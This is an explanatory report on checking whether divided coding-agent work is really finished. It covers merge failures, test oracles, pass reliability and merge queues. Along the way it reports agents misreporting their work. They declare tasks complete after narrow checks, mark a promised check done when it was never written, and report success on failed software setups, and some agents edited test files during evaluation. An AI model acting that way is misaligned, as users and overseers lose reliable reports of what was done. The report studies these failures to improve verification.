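# Executable acceptance checks and model judgment for confirming that an agent has finished its task

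## How agent work is divided, merged and declared finished

A coding agent is a language model that takes a request, then repeatedly runs commands, edits files and reads the output until it reports that the task is complete. In products such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code, one agent can also hand parts of a request to others. To check whether the combined work does what the user asked for, a system can run it and observe what happens, or give a language model the request and some evidence and ask for a verdict. Both methods sometimes give wrong answers, and researchers have measured how often, mostly on programming tasks.

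### Dividing, merging and stopping

The main agent receives the user's request, called the parent goal, and splits it into subtasks. It gives each subtask to a subagent, a separate agent with its own conversation, which does the work and reports back. The main agent then combines the parts into a merged result, normally a single codebase. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) gives the usual reasons for dividing work this way. Models do better on small, clearly specified problems, each subagent starts with a context that holds only its own task, and independent subtasks can run at the same time.

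*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the products differ in handling the work that subagents return. In Codex, results arrive one by one while the main agent keeps working. In Claude Code, the main agent writes a script that sets out the stages and their dependencies. In Kimi Code, the main agent launches a batch of subagents and waits for all of them.

That wait can leave the work unfinished at the deadline. In one run that Li and colleagues trace, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences, from its documentation and a working copy of the program. The main agent first wrote the code that all the commands would share. After 17.5 minutes it handed 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited, assuming they could run for two hours. Two subagents reported completion, the deadline cut off the other 18, and the main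 agent never did the merging and final testing it had planned. The code left in the folder built without error and passed 92 of the benchmark's 440 tests. The basic `seq` command was missing because the subagent responsible for it had never written the file.

Unless time runs out, the main agent usually decides for itself when the work is done. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared single agents, which decide on their own when to stop, with main agents that were allowed to use subagents and left to decide "how to integrate and verify their contributions". The researchers read all 17 single-agent runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard tasks, and in every one the agent stopped right after a check passed. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's own tests had never connected to a database. On atlas, another database tool, the single agent stopped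 with 47% of the benchmark's tests passing, while a run with subagents reached 77%.

Li and colleagues found a similar fault in a divided task. Four subagents had each written a module, and the main agent compared the merged program's normal output and exit codes with what the task required. It had already noted that the error messages were simplified, but it declared the task complete without checking the error output. The researchers classed only 18 of the 804 coordination failures they catalogued as completion without full verification. Subagents whose work ended too early accounted for 128. But the single-agent runs on hard tasks suggest that agents often stop after too narrow a check even when there is nothing to coordinate.

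### Kinds of test

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests differ in how much of the program they cover. A unit test exercises one function or module alone, and an integration test exercises several modules together. An end-to-end test uses the finished program as a user would, from input to visible result. Google's *Larger Testing*, a chapter on the company's own practice, says that tests of the largest scope typically involve several real dependencies and fewer "test doubles", which are stand-ins for components such as a database. Authors disagree about where a unit test ends and an integration test begins, but the difference in scope matters a lot for divided work.

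Lyu and colleagues' results on two benchmarks show that tests of separate modules can indicate rapid progress before there is a merged program. NL2Repo asks for a Python library and tests each module separately, while ProgramBench asks for a whole program and tests it from end to end. After five minutes on NL2Repo, runs with subagents were passing 47% of the tests and single agents 17%. On ProgramBench, neither was passing any, because no test can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The main agent wrote that file at a median of 11.6 minutes when it had subagents to manage and 9.0 minutes when it worked alone.

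Both benchmarks use hidden tests, which the agent can neither see nor change, so it has to judge for itself whether it has finished. Agents working for real users are normally in the same position, because users seldom supply a complete test suite with the request.

Benchmarks built from real software repairs sort their tests into two groups. *StatePortal* (2026) defines them by running the test suite on the code before and after the human repair. A fail-to-pass test fails before the repair and passes after it, so it checks for the change the repair was meant to make. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it checks for regressions, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this kind, accepts a solution only if both groups of tests pass.

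Earlier tests need to be re-run because later changes can break features that once worked. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests agents on web applications that grow through a series of requests, and re-runs earlier tests after later requests. Of the tests that had once passed, 5.2% no longer passed in full. Some of the re-run tests had never passed, so a failure on a re-run is not always a regression.

### Running the result or asking a model

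An executable check tests the merged result by running a build command, a test suite, a script that inspects files or a database, or the program itself. It returns the output, typically a pass or failure for each test, with error messages. In a model judgment, a model is given the request and evidence about the work, such as the changed code, screenshots or a log of the agent's actions, and returns a verdict or a score, often with reasons.

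Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid solution departs from the expected pattern. It notes that model-based checks handle open-ended work and catch nuance, but they cost more, can give different verdicts on the same work, and need calibration against human graders.

The evidence used to check a task matters as much as whether a script or a model does the checking. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A script can query the database. A model that reads only the conversation has to rely on the agent's report, while one that also receives the query result can judge the outcome much more reliably. Similarly, when an agent operates a web browser, a confirmation page can appear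 even though no order was placed.

### Where the right answer comes from

Executable checks and model judgment both need an outside standard of correctness. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. It returns false for 1900, which is correct because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, but running the function does not reveal that. Software testers call the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct the test oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one the oracle problem. The leap-year rule is easy to look up, but for most programs nobody has worked out the right answers in advance.

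Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what a person would cite to defend the verdict. This may be a written specification, a separate program that does the same job, an earlier version, criteria that a person supplies, or only a general sign of trouble such as a crash. Some oracles take the current code or its existing tests as the standard, so they catch later changes but not bugs that are already there. Others rely only on what a language model learned in training. Of the 83 studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 42 described oracles that needed no external specification.

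The source of an oracle's standard of correctness is separate from whether code or a model applies it. In 65 of the 83 studies, a model wrote the oracle and another mechanism, usually ordinary execution, applied it. In 16, the model was the judge. An executed test may therefore encode only a model's guess about the right answer, while a model judge may be applying a detailed specification. Mughal and Bilal's ranking of sources is conceptual, because they did not measure error rates by source. They also note that a bad specification can be a worse guide than a good reference program.

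ProgramBench gives the agent an unusual advantage, because it can run the original program and its own on the same inputs and compare the results, a method called differential testing. NL2Repo provides only a written specification, which is closer to ordinary work, but a specification may not settle every question about correct behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that each system has a single true oracle, because engineers and users may differ about what behaviour is correct. A parent goal of two or three sentences leaves plenty of room for such differences.

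### How much a pass is worth

A check can pass work that is wrong (a false accept) or fail work that is right (a false reject). The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing because authors use them in opposite senses. In *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), a false negative is a failure that the oracle reports as a pass. But Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, count accepting a wrong solution as a false positive.

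The seqtk build was a false accept, if one takes the build as the check. What a user wants to know is how often this happens among the results that pass. Let p be the share of results that are correct, t the share of correct results that the check accepts, and a the share of wrong results that it accepts. Then p·t of all results are correct and accepted, (1−p)·a are wrong and accepted, and the reliability of a pass is the correct part of everything accepted:

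reliability = p·t / (p·t + (1−p)·a)

Suppose that a check accepts 95% of correct results and 30% of wrong ones, and that 100 results come in.

| Correct results out of 100 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Reliability of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66.5 | 9 | 88% |
| 40 | 38 | 18 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 27 | 26% |

The check is the same in every row, but work that passes is less likely to be correct when the work is usually wrong, because there are more wrong results to accept and fewer right ones. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) expresses the same relation in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by t/a, here a little over 3. Odds of 70 to 30 become about 7.4 to 1, and odds of 40 to 60 become about 2.1 to 1. If t equals a, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

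Only the ratio of t to a matters for reliability, so a check that rejects many correct results can still give trustworthy passes. With t at 0.50 and a at 0.10, and 70 of 100 results correct, 92% of passes are right, but the check also rejects 35 correct results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a real case of such losses. An agent that made one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified issue solved 32.5% of them. Discarding the patches that a model evaluator scored below 0.5 lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the evaluator rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

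Measured values of t and a vary widely. Iyengar reports that model judges accepted 93% of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and 51% of wrong ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write executable checks for agents' work and found the opposite weakness. Depending on the model, the checks accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. The tasks differ, so these results don't show which method is better, but they do show that a single accuracy figure would describe either one poorly.

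Both rates also depend on the model that does the work. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked solutions to short programming problems with the original, rather thin tests, and used a much larger test suite as the truth. Among solutions that passed the thin tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Iyengar found, in the same kind of data, that wrong solutions from stronger models were *more* likely to pass: a, the rate at which wrong solutions pass, rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model produces fewer wrong solutions, even though the check misses more of them. Suppose that t, the rate at which correct solutions pass, is 1, and that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. The formula then gives 88% of the weak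 model's passes as correct and 97% of the strong model's. Anyone who changes the model has to measure both rates again.

Many systems repeat the work until the check passes, but this does not remove the limit. If the attempts are independent, Iyengar's formula gives the share of tasks that end in a correct result as the reliability of a pass multiplied by the chance that some attempt passes. In the 40-correct case, five attempts bring that chance to 98%, but only 67% of the tasks end in a correct result. More attempts make a pass more likely but cannot raise the share of correct results above 68%.

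Dividing a task tends to lower p. If the merged result is correct only when every subtask is, and errors are independent, the subtasks' probabilities of being correct multiply, which Aksu calls the serial law. With twenty subtasks that are each right 95% of the time, the whole is fully correct about 36% of the time, and the check in the table would then be right in about 64% of its passes. Semantic conflicts, in which changes merge cleanly but behave wrongly together, would lower both figures further. On the hardest benchmarks p can be lower still. In 300 runs on ProgramBench tasks, with and without subagents, Li and colleagues recorded no program that passed every test. Any check that accepted one of those programs as fully correct would be making a false accept, whatever its t and a.

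## Failures that appear only after subtask results are merged

The estimate that twenty subtasks produce a fully correct result about 36% of the time assumes that correct parts make a correct whole. This is often true, but each agent usually writes and tests its part on code that lacks the other agents' latest changes, so two parts that work separately can fail when merged.

### A stale price

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) presents STALE, a benchmark for such failures, and uses a small price service as an example. The service reads and writes prices directly in a database, and two agents change the service at the same time.

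Agent A adds a cache, which keeps prices in memory to save database reads. If a product isn't in the cache, the new `get_price` function copies its price there from the database. It then returns the cached price. Agent A also changes `update_price` to delete the product's cache entry after writing a new price to the database, so that the next read fetches the new price.

Agent B starts from the original code and adds `bulk_update`, a one-line function that writes a set of prices to the database. The original code has no cache, so the function doesn't need to do anything else.

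Git, the standard version-control program, merges the two changes without a conflict. Suppose that product x costs 100 and that the cache is empty.

| Step in the merged program | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price of x | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Set x to 80 with `bulk_update` | 80 | 100 | none |
| Read the price of x again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

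The second read should return 80, but `get_price` finds x in the cache and doesn't query the database. Neither agent made a mistake in its own version. Agent A introduced a rule that any function that changes a price must also clear that price's cache entry. Agent B hadn't seen the rule and wrote a function that breaks it.

The agents' own tests could easily miss this. A test exposes the fault only if it reads a price, updates it in bulk and reads it again. Agent A's version has no bulk update to test, and Agent B has little reason to include the first read because it makes no difference without a cache.

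*Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts*, a 2021 study of merge tools, distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a textual conflict, both changes edit the same line. In a compiling conflict, the edits combine cleanly but the result does not compile. In a dynamic conflict, the result compiles but crashes or behaves unexpectedly. Compiling and dynamic conflicts are both semantic conflicts, and the stale price is a dynamic one. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives another example, in which a text-cleaning function normalises whitespace twice. Two developers notice the redundancy, and one deletes the first call while the other deletes the second. The merge applies both deletions, so the function no longer normalises whitespace.

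The general point long predates coding agents. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed axioms for adequacy criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a program has been tested enough. Under the anticomposition axiom, tests that are adequate for each of two programs need not be adequate for the program that runs one after the other. Suppose the criterion requires tests to cover every path through the code, and each program contains one two-way choice. Two tests can cover both paths through each program, but the combined program has four paths. The axiom establishes that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Kaiser and Perry (1988), in *INFUSE Test Management*, applied the axioms to object-oriented programs and described a system that partly automates building new test suites at each level of integration.

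### Counting only the failures that merging causes

A merged program can fail a test because the parts interfere, or because one part was wrong all along. To separate the two, Xia and colleagues run the tests on each patch (a set of code edits) alone and then on the merged code. If F stands for the set of tests that fail in each case, their measure is the number of tests that fail only after the merge:

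interference = number of tests in F(merged) that are in neither F(A) nor F(B)

Three newly failing tests may have one cause, so the researchers also record whether any tests newly fail. They merge the same patches they tested individually, because an agent that repeated the task might write different code. They leave out pairs in which either patch fails its own task's tests.

The comparison works only if the same tests run on every version of the code. Suppose patch B breaks an old feature that only task A's tests cover. If the evaluation runs only B's tests on patch B but runs both sets on the merged code, the failure first appears after the merge and looks like interference, although B alone caused it. Xia and colleagues made this mistake in their first round of grading. Some agents had also edited the test files, which could stop the hidden tests from applying consistently. Once the researchers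 discarded those edits and ran the combined tests on every version, nearly all the apparent interference between reviewed changes disappeared.

Taken literally, however, the corrected formula also misses some real interference. A test of A's new feature normally fails with patch B alone, because B's version lacks the feature, so the formula excludes that test even if the merge breaks the feature. The stale price would score zero, because any test for it has to call `bulk_update`, which does not exist in A's version. The formula does count damage to behaviour that worked with each patch alone, such as an older feature that breaks only when the patches are combined.

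### Why the measured rates differ so much

Xia and colleagues first looked for interference in the history of Django, a Python web framework. They paired pull requests (proposed code changes) that edited a common file, then kept the pairs whose human-written patches merged without a textual conflict and whose tests worked from a shared starting version. This left 417 of the 4,262 candidate pairs. A coding model did the two tasks in each pair separately, and the researchers merged its patches. In 834 runs, they found interference once, in a single test.

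They then deliberately created conflicts using 12 of Django's helper functions, which are small functions that other code calls. A script changed each helper in three ways: renaming it, adding a required argument, or wrapping its result in an object. GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the helper, without seeing the change. For example, the helper `phone2numeric` turns the letters in a phone number into digits, and the model wrote a function that strips spaces and hyphens from a number and then calls `phone2numeric`. This function worked alone and merged cleanly with the scripted patch that renamed the helper, but the merged code stopped with an error because the function still called the old name. Failures of this kind occurred in 105 of 108 runs.

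Most of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. By the time a pull request enters Django's history, its developers and reviewers have had a chance to fix any clash with other recent work. Real changes to shared functions also often add to them without breaking existing calls. In one of the historical pairs, the first pull request changed the arguments of the `as_sql` method and the second added code that called it, but calls in the old form still worked. The scripted changes always broke the old form, and the model's task always required it to use the helper.

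The scoring differed too. On the constructed tasks, a run counted if the model's code passed alone but failed after merging cleanly, whether or not the same test would also fail with the scripted patch alone. The gap in the formula therefore did not affect this result, but it may have lowered the count for the reviewed pairs. However, in the pairs the researchers examined, the original human patches also merged without failing any hidden tests.

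Neither rate measures how often parallel agents interfere with each other in practice, because one comes from work that people had already reviewed and the other from tasks designed to fail. Xia and colleagues say that a real estimate would need records of what parallel agents produced before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

The constructed tasks show that missing information caused most of the failures. When the model received a short message describing the other change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. Some of the rest failed because the model learned of a new required argument and edited the helper itself, which caused a textual conflict. In a simpler experiment with four made-up helpers, a message of about 130 tokens (roughly a hundred words) cut the average number of interfering failures from 2.50 to 0.04. But these messages were complete and accurate, and they described finished changes.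 If the other agent is still working, only a plan or a partial patch may be available.

The closest evidence of how often this happens in practice comes from human developers. In *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013) replayed past merges from three open-source projects and found textual conflicts in 16% of them. Another 1% merged cleanly but failed to build, and 6% built but failed tests, so the version-control system did not detect about a third of all conflicts. The rate of test failures ranged from 3% of merges in one project to 28% in another.

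Those figures could be too high, because Brun and colleagues counted a conflict whenever the merged code failed, which could include faults that one developer had already committed. They could also be too low, because a test suite misses any conflict that none of its tests exercises. In *Build Conflicts in The Wild*, Da Silva, Borba and Pires (2022) studied failed builds and traced the conflicts behind them to developers changing files without fully knowing what their teammates were doing. Agents working in isolation often know even less about each other's changes.

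### Two agents with two requests

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when agents write related features separately. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents one feature each in the same open-source library. The features are compatible, since a human-written solution implements them together and passes all their tests. After merging the agents' patches, the researchers run both features' tests on the result. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks when one agent wrote both features, but only 183 when two agents wrote one each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 and 168, respectively. These are 2025 models, and the failures include textual conflicts as well as semantic ones.

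The paired agents could send each other messages, which helped them avoid textual conflicts but did not otherwise make more of the finished programs correct. With an ordinary Git merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. After the researchers' software resolved the textual conflicts it could, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents mostly discussed who would edit which lines. In one failed run, two agents agreed on line ranges but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

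Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built two sets of paired requests. "Contradictory" requests need changes to the same code that no simple merge can combine, although one careful implementation can satisfy both. "Complementary" requests depend on a shared interface, such as a value that one part produces and the other reads. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded on 62% of the contradictory pairs and 86% of the complementary ones. Two agents, each unaware of the other, succeeded on 16% and 57%, even though the evaluation tried three ways of merging their work and accepted any that passed.

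In another experiment, the researchers tested whether checking the parts is enough. They gave each agent the hidden tests for its own contradictory request, so that it could keep fixing its code until it passed. Joint success rose only to 38%, while a single agent with both requests and both sets of tests reached 98%.

On the contradictory tasks, the problem usually appeared as a merge conflict. In 58% of failures, each half passed its own tests but no combination worked, and nearly all of those cases produced a textual conflict. In one such case, two agents changed the function that checks whether a name is valid in Ansible, a tool for automating system administration. One rewrote the rules for a single name, and the other added an option to accept several names joined by dots. Both edited the same lines, and neither stacking the edits nor using an automatic conflict resolver produced code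 that passed both sets of tests. When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, it combined the two changes correctly.

In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the halves merged without a conflict but were inconsistent in a name, a function's arguments or the form of some data. Mediratta and colleagues selected tasks that require coordination, so these percentages don't measure how often such mismatches occur in ordinary work. They also studied requests from separate people, whereas subtasks normally come from one main agent with access to the whole parent goal.

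In one of their comparisons, which is closer to that arrangement, a main agent received both requests and had to delegate each to a subagent without writing any code itself. With Opus 4.8, it succeeded on 58% of contradictory pairs and 77% of complementary ones, not far below the single agent. Across six setups with open models, delegation lowered success more, from 60% to 46% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones. So a planner that sees both requests can prevent many of these failures, but dividing the work still lowers the success rate.

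Telling the agents about each other helped much less. For Opus 4.8, it raised success on contradictory pairs from 16% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the best messaging method reached 32%. Most agents sent messages before they began editing, but their partners never read about a third of the messages and read fewer than a quarter before making their own first edit. An agent that reads a message after it starts editing may already have built its code around a different interface.

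### How merged work goes wrong

Li and colleagues provide the broadest catalogue of coordination failures between a main agent and its subagents. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, with and without subagents, for 2,124 runs in all. Annotators read all 1,062 runs that allowed subagents and catalogued 804 failures in 650 of them.

| Type of problem | Instances | Most frequent pattern |
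|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 | One agent overwrites another's finished output (120) |
| Managing subagents while they run | 233 | A subagent stops before it has finished (128) |
| Dividing the task | 229 | Too many subagents use up the time or resources (154) |
| Passing on information | 75 | A replacement subagent repeats earlier work (25) |

These counts are of faults in the process, and some of the runs still produced a correct program. Dividing the work also helped on some benchmarks. With subagents, Claude Code's success rate rose from 7% to 21% on LoopsBench, which has the longest tasks, but fell from 83% to 59% on the short repairs of SWE-bench Verified.

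#### Mismatched data and interfaces

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) split the writing of single Python classes between two agents. Each wrote half of the functions without seeing the constructor, the code that sets up the data they share. One agent was told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, which look up items by key. In a class for student records, the first agent set up the scores as a list. The second agent's code tried to store each score under a key made from the student and the course, which a Python list does not allow. The merged class passed none of its 31 tests, while a class written by a single agent with the full documentation passed 30.

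Across 51 classes, the merged halves passed 58% of tests on average when the agents had full documentation and 25% when they had only the functions' names and arguments. A single agent, which could see the constructor, passed 89% and 56% under the same two conditions. The documentation helped the pair because it often named the data structure to use, which could override the agents' opposite default choices.

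Merging accounts for only part of this gap. In the student-records example, the first agent's function for adding a student took an ID and a name, while the specification called for a name, a grade and a major, so the function would have failed its tests even before merging. Chacón Sartori also argues that the opposing instructions did not create the problem, since a gap of about 16 percentage points remained when both agents could see the constructor. But the agents still had those instructions in that experiment, so it cannot show how often agents would disagree without them.

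In the study's repair experiment, a third agent received both halves and tried to combine them into a working class. With the full documentation, it passed 89% of tests, about the same as a single agent working from the start. It passed 53% when given only names and arguments, and adding an automatic report of where the halves conflicted did not improve that average. The report could show that one half used a list and the other a dictionary, but not which one the class needed.

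Tests written by one agent can also conflict with code written by another. Li and colleagues describe a Kimi Code run in which one subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while another subagent's tests expected text such as "755". Other tests assumed that functions took different arguments. When the main agent first ran the tests on the combined library, nine failed. The failures revealed the conflict, but the main agent still had to work out whether the code or the tests matched the parent goal.

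Li and colleagues' annotators recorded only five cases in which subagents lacked an agreed interface, compared with 213 in which agents wrote to the same or related files without coordination. The experiments built around mismatched interfaces may therefore misrepresent which problems are most common when one main agent plans the work.

#### Overwritten work

When subagents write to one shared folder, version control may never report a conflict, because the later file replaces the earlier one. In a Codex run, the main agent had written and built a Rust program when a subagent replaced the program's main file with one organised differently. The earlier successful build was then no longer evidence that the code in the folder would build. The main agent noticed and reconciled the two versions, and the program passed its test.

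Shared files can also invalidate a check. Two Claude Code subagents happened to use the same temporary folder for their test data. One deleted the folder and created its own, so the other kept testing with the wrong input. Another subagent replaced the computer's copy of Git, so later commands in that run used the altered program.

Agents that work in turn avoid simultaneous edits, but a later agent can still remove earlier work. When Mediratta and colleagues had agents take turns on contradictory requests, the receiving agent deleted at least half of its predecessor's new lines in 23% of handovers. Both requests succeeded in 26% of the runs with such a deletion and in 55% of the others. The researchers expected showing agents the edit history to help, but these deletions rose from 15% to 30% of handovers. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt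 at their own task.

#### Missing parts

Sometimes the main agent never assigns a necessary part of the task. In a run that Li and colleagues examined, Kimi Code had to rebuild a Python library called verifiers. It assigned the parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a mock client to five subagents, but did not assign the core module to any of them. One subagent reported that the missing classes prevented end-to-end testing. The submitted library passed none of the benchmark's tests. Checking each subtask separately cannot reveal such an omission, because no subtask includes the missing part.

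An agent may also report work that it has not done. In one CooperBench run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later marked it as complete. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy of the code and relied on the report, but the check was missing after the merge. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and traced 32% to broken commitments like this one. In 42%, an agent explained its work clearly, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

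#### No time left to integrate

The seqtk run built successfully but passed only 92 of 440 tests. Some parts were missing, and the run was short of time. Each subagent had instructions to compare its commands with the original program, so every part had a check. The deadline cut off 18 subagents, five of which had already written their source files, and the main agent never got to test the parts together.

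Kimi Code failed another task, a rebuild of the log highlighter tailspin, before it had any code to merge. It sent 17 subagents to investigate how the original program behaved but assigned none to write the new one. The main agent waited for all their reports, ran out of time while planning the code and passed none of the 785 tests.

A final check can also come too early. In seven of the cases Li and colleagues catalogued, an agent changed the code after verification, so the user received a version the check had not covered.

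## Running the merged result: builds, test suites and end-to-end runs

An executable check of divided work has to run on the exact version the user will receive, after the last merge and the last edit. It usually has several steps, with the fastest first, because running a browser test on a program that does not compile wastes time.

### Six steps and six faults

Suppose a small shop has a website that lists its products, and the owner asks for a way to order them. A customer should be able to choose a product and quantity, press a button and see the total, and the shop's stock should fall by the quantity ordered. One agent works on the database, one on the web page, and one on the API, the server code that takes requests from the page and reads or writes the database. Each agent uses simple stand-ins for the parts the others are writing. All three report success, and the main agent merges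 their work without a textual conflict.

| Step | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean checkout | The committed files, on an empty machine | The repository holds everything that setup needs | Whether the code compiles |
| Build | The source code and its dependencies | The parts fit together as far as the compiler can check | Whether the program behaves correctly |
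| Existing test suite | The built program and the tests that predate the request | Old features still work where tests cover them | New features, and old ones without tests |
| Integration tests | Several real parts, such as the API and the database | Those parts work together on the tested inputs | The other parts, and the program as a whole |
| End-to-end run | The whole program, operated through its web page | One user's path gives the right visible result | Other paths, and effects that the page doesn't show |
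| Inspection of the resulting state | The database or files after the run | The run had the intended effect on the records inspected | Records and inputs that nobody checked |

In the clean checkout, a script copies the committed files to an empty machine, installs the listed dependencies and tries to create the database, but stops because `schema.sql`, the file that defines the tables, is missing. The database agent wrote the file in its own folder, where everything worked, but never committed it to version control. The main agent commits the file and starts again from the first step, as it does after every later repair, because a repair can break something that worked before.

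The build then fails because the API calls a function named `saveOrder`, but the database agent named it `createOrder`. The project uses TypeScript, whose compiler catches the mismatch by checking names and data types before the program runs. Plain Python has no such step, so the error would appear only when a test or a customer placed an order.

Once the names match, the main agent runs the tests that came with the website. One fails because the product list shows a mug at £1,200 instead of £12. The database agent had switched from pounds to pence to avoid rounding errors, but the old listing code still treats the numbers as pounds. The compiler could not detect the change because both prices are numbers. The tests that came with the website do not cover placing an order.

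An integration test sends an order through the API to a real database, which rejects it. The API marks each new order as "new", but the database accepts only "pending", "paid" and "sent". The API agent's own tests had passed because their stand-in database accepted anything. The value of this step depends on who writes the integration tests and how well those tests catch errors.

For the end-to-end run, a script opens the page in a browser, chooses two mugs and presses the button. The page shows a total of £12 instead of £24 because it sends the quantity as `qty`, while the API reads `quantity` and defaults to one if that field is missing. The integration test missed the fault because it sent `quantity` to the API directly. The software developer Simon Willison reports that when agents try out running code, they often find problems that automated tests missed.

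After that repair the page looks right, with two mugs and £24, but a script that queries the database shows that the stock has fallen from 10 to 6. The database agent had added a rule that lowers the stock whenever the program saves an order, and the API agent had written code that does the same. Either change would have been correct alone, but together they subtract the two mugs twice.

A state check should also look for changes nobody asked for, such as a drop in the stock of other products. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 office tasks. Its scripts inspect the finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations, give credit for each requirement met and deduct credit for damage the user would have to repair. The best model scored 17.91 and human workers scored 27.79. The scores alone don't show whether the human work was poor or the scripts were too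 strict.

The shop's program could pass all six steps and still be wrong, because none of these checks tested an order for more mugs than the shop had.

### Testing the merge before it becomes the main version

Checking one agent's branch, its separate copy of the code, would have revealed only two of the six faults, the missing file and the changed prices. The mismatched function name, order status and quantity field, and the double reduction in stock, each arose from the combined work of two agents, as did the stale price in the STALE benchmark.

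Suppose changes A and B both start from the main version M. Tests on the branches cover M+A and M+B, but after both merges the main version is M+A+B, which nobody has tested. Software teams had this problem long before coding agents. Graydon Hoare, who created the Rust programming language, gave the usual remedy in *Not Rocket Science Rule*: "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests".

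A merge queue closes this gap by taking the changes in order. It merges A into M, runs the checks on the result, and makes that result the new main version only if they pass. Then it merges B into the new main version and runs the checks again. If they fail, the main version stays as it was and B goes back to its author. Jane Street's *Making never break the build scale* explains that testing code only after it has joined the main version exposes everyone to its bugs and leaves the team to work out whose change caused the failure.

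The rule protects only behaviour that the tests cover, so a queue could still have let the stale-price code through.

A simple queue, which checks changes one after another, is also slow. If a check takes m minutes, n changes need at least m × n minutes. At Jane Street, a trading firm, a full build took two hours or more, and a change sometimes needed 24 hours to get through. GitHub (2024) merges hundreds of pull requests a day through its queue. If a simple queue ran a ten-minute check on each of 300 pull requests, one day's checks would take 50 hours.

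Queues therefore take shortcuts, which Danjou describes in *Merge queues built for humans*. With speculation, the queue tests M+A, M+A+B and M+A+B+C at the same time, assuming all will pass. If they do, testing three changes takes about as long as testing one. If A fails, the other two results are useless because both include A. With batching, the queue merges several changes and runs the checks once, then splits the batch if they fail to find the change that caused the failure. If each change independently has a 95% chance of passing, a batch of eight passes about 66% of the time.

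Danjou, who sells merge-queue software, argues that when agents submit the changes, a team is limited by whether it can afford to run its tests hundreds of times a day. Anthropic reports that source control became its biggest development bottleneck as its merges per day grew more than tenfold. A main agent with three subagents has a short queue, so it can merge and check their results one at a time, which also identifies the merge that caused a failure.

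### Re-executing the real task

An agent can run real software, see it succeed and still have checked the wrong thing. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when agents set up published research software. Each of the 51 tasks gives an agent a paper, its code and a new virtual machine without the task-specific software. After the agent finishes, a hidden verifier runs a short version of an experiment from the paper.

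The verifier has two layers, and the setup has to pass both. The first searches the run's log for general signs of failure, such as missing dependencies, compilation errors and crashes. If it finds none, the second looks for evidence specific to the task, such as an output file or a running service.

One task involves AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning a language model that trains a small number of added parameters and decides during training where they are most useful. The verifier runs the repository's own training script, cut down to 64 examples and three training steps. It requires the script to run on the GPU without crashing and produce new output files, including one from the component that allocates the added parameters. An agent using GPT-5.3-Codex had tested the installed library on a toy model and reported success after the test passed. The verifier's run then stopped because the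 training script needed a package that the agent had never installed.

The five models that Wang and colleagues tested, all since replaced by newer ones, succeeded on 8% to 51% of tasks. The first layer caught 82 of the 181 failed runs, and the second caught the other 99. A verifier with only the first layer would have passed 173 runs. If we treat the two-layer verdict as correct, 74 of those passes (43%) would have been right.

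In 102 of the failures, the agent ended the run itself, and in 60 of those it reported success. The three highest-scoring models always ran a meaningful part of the software before they stopped, but they tested the wrong target, tested something easier than the verifier's experiment, or missed a requirement of the task. Agents' reports of incomplete work were more trustworthy. Of the 33 runs that agents ended by reporting partial success, only one passed.

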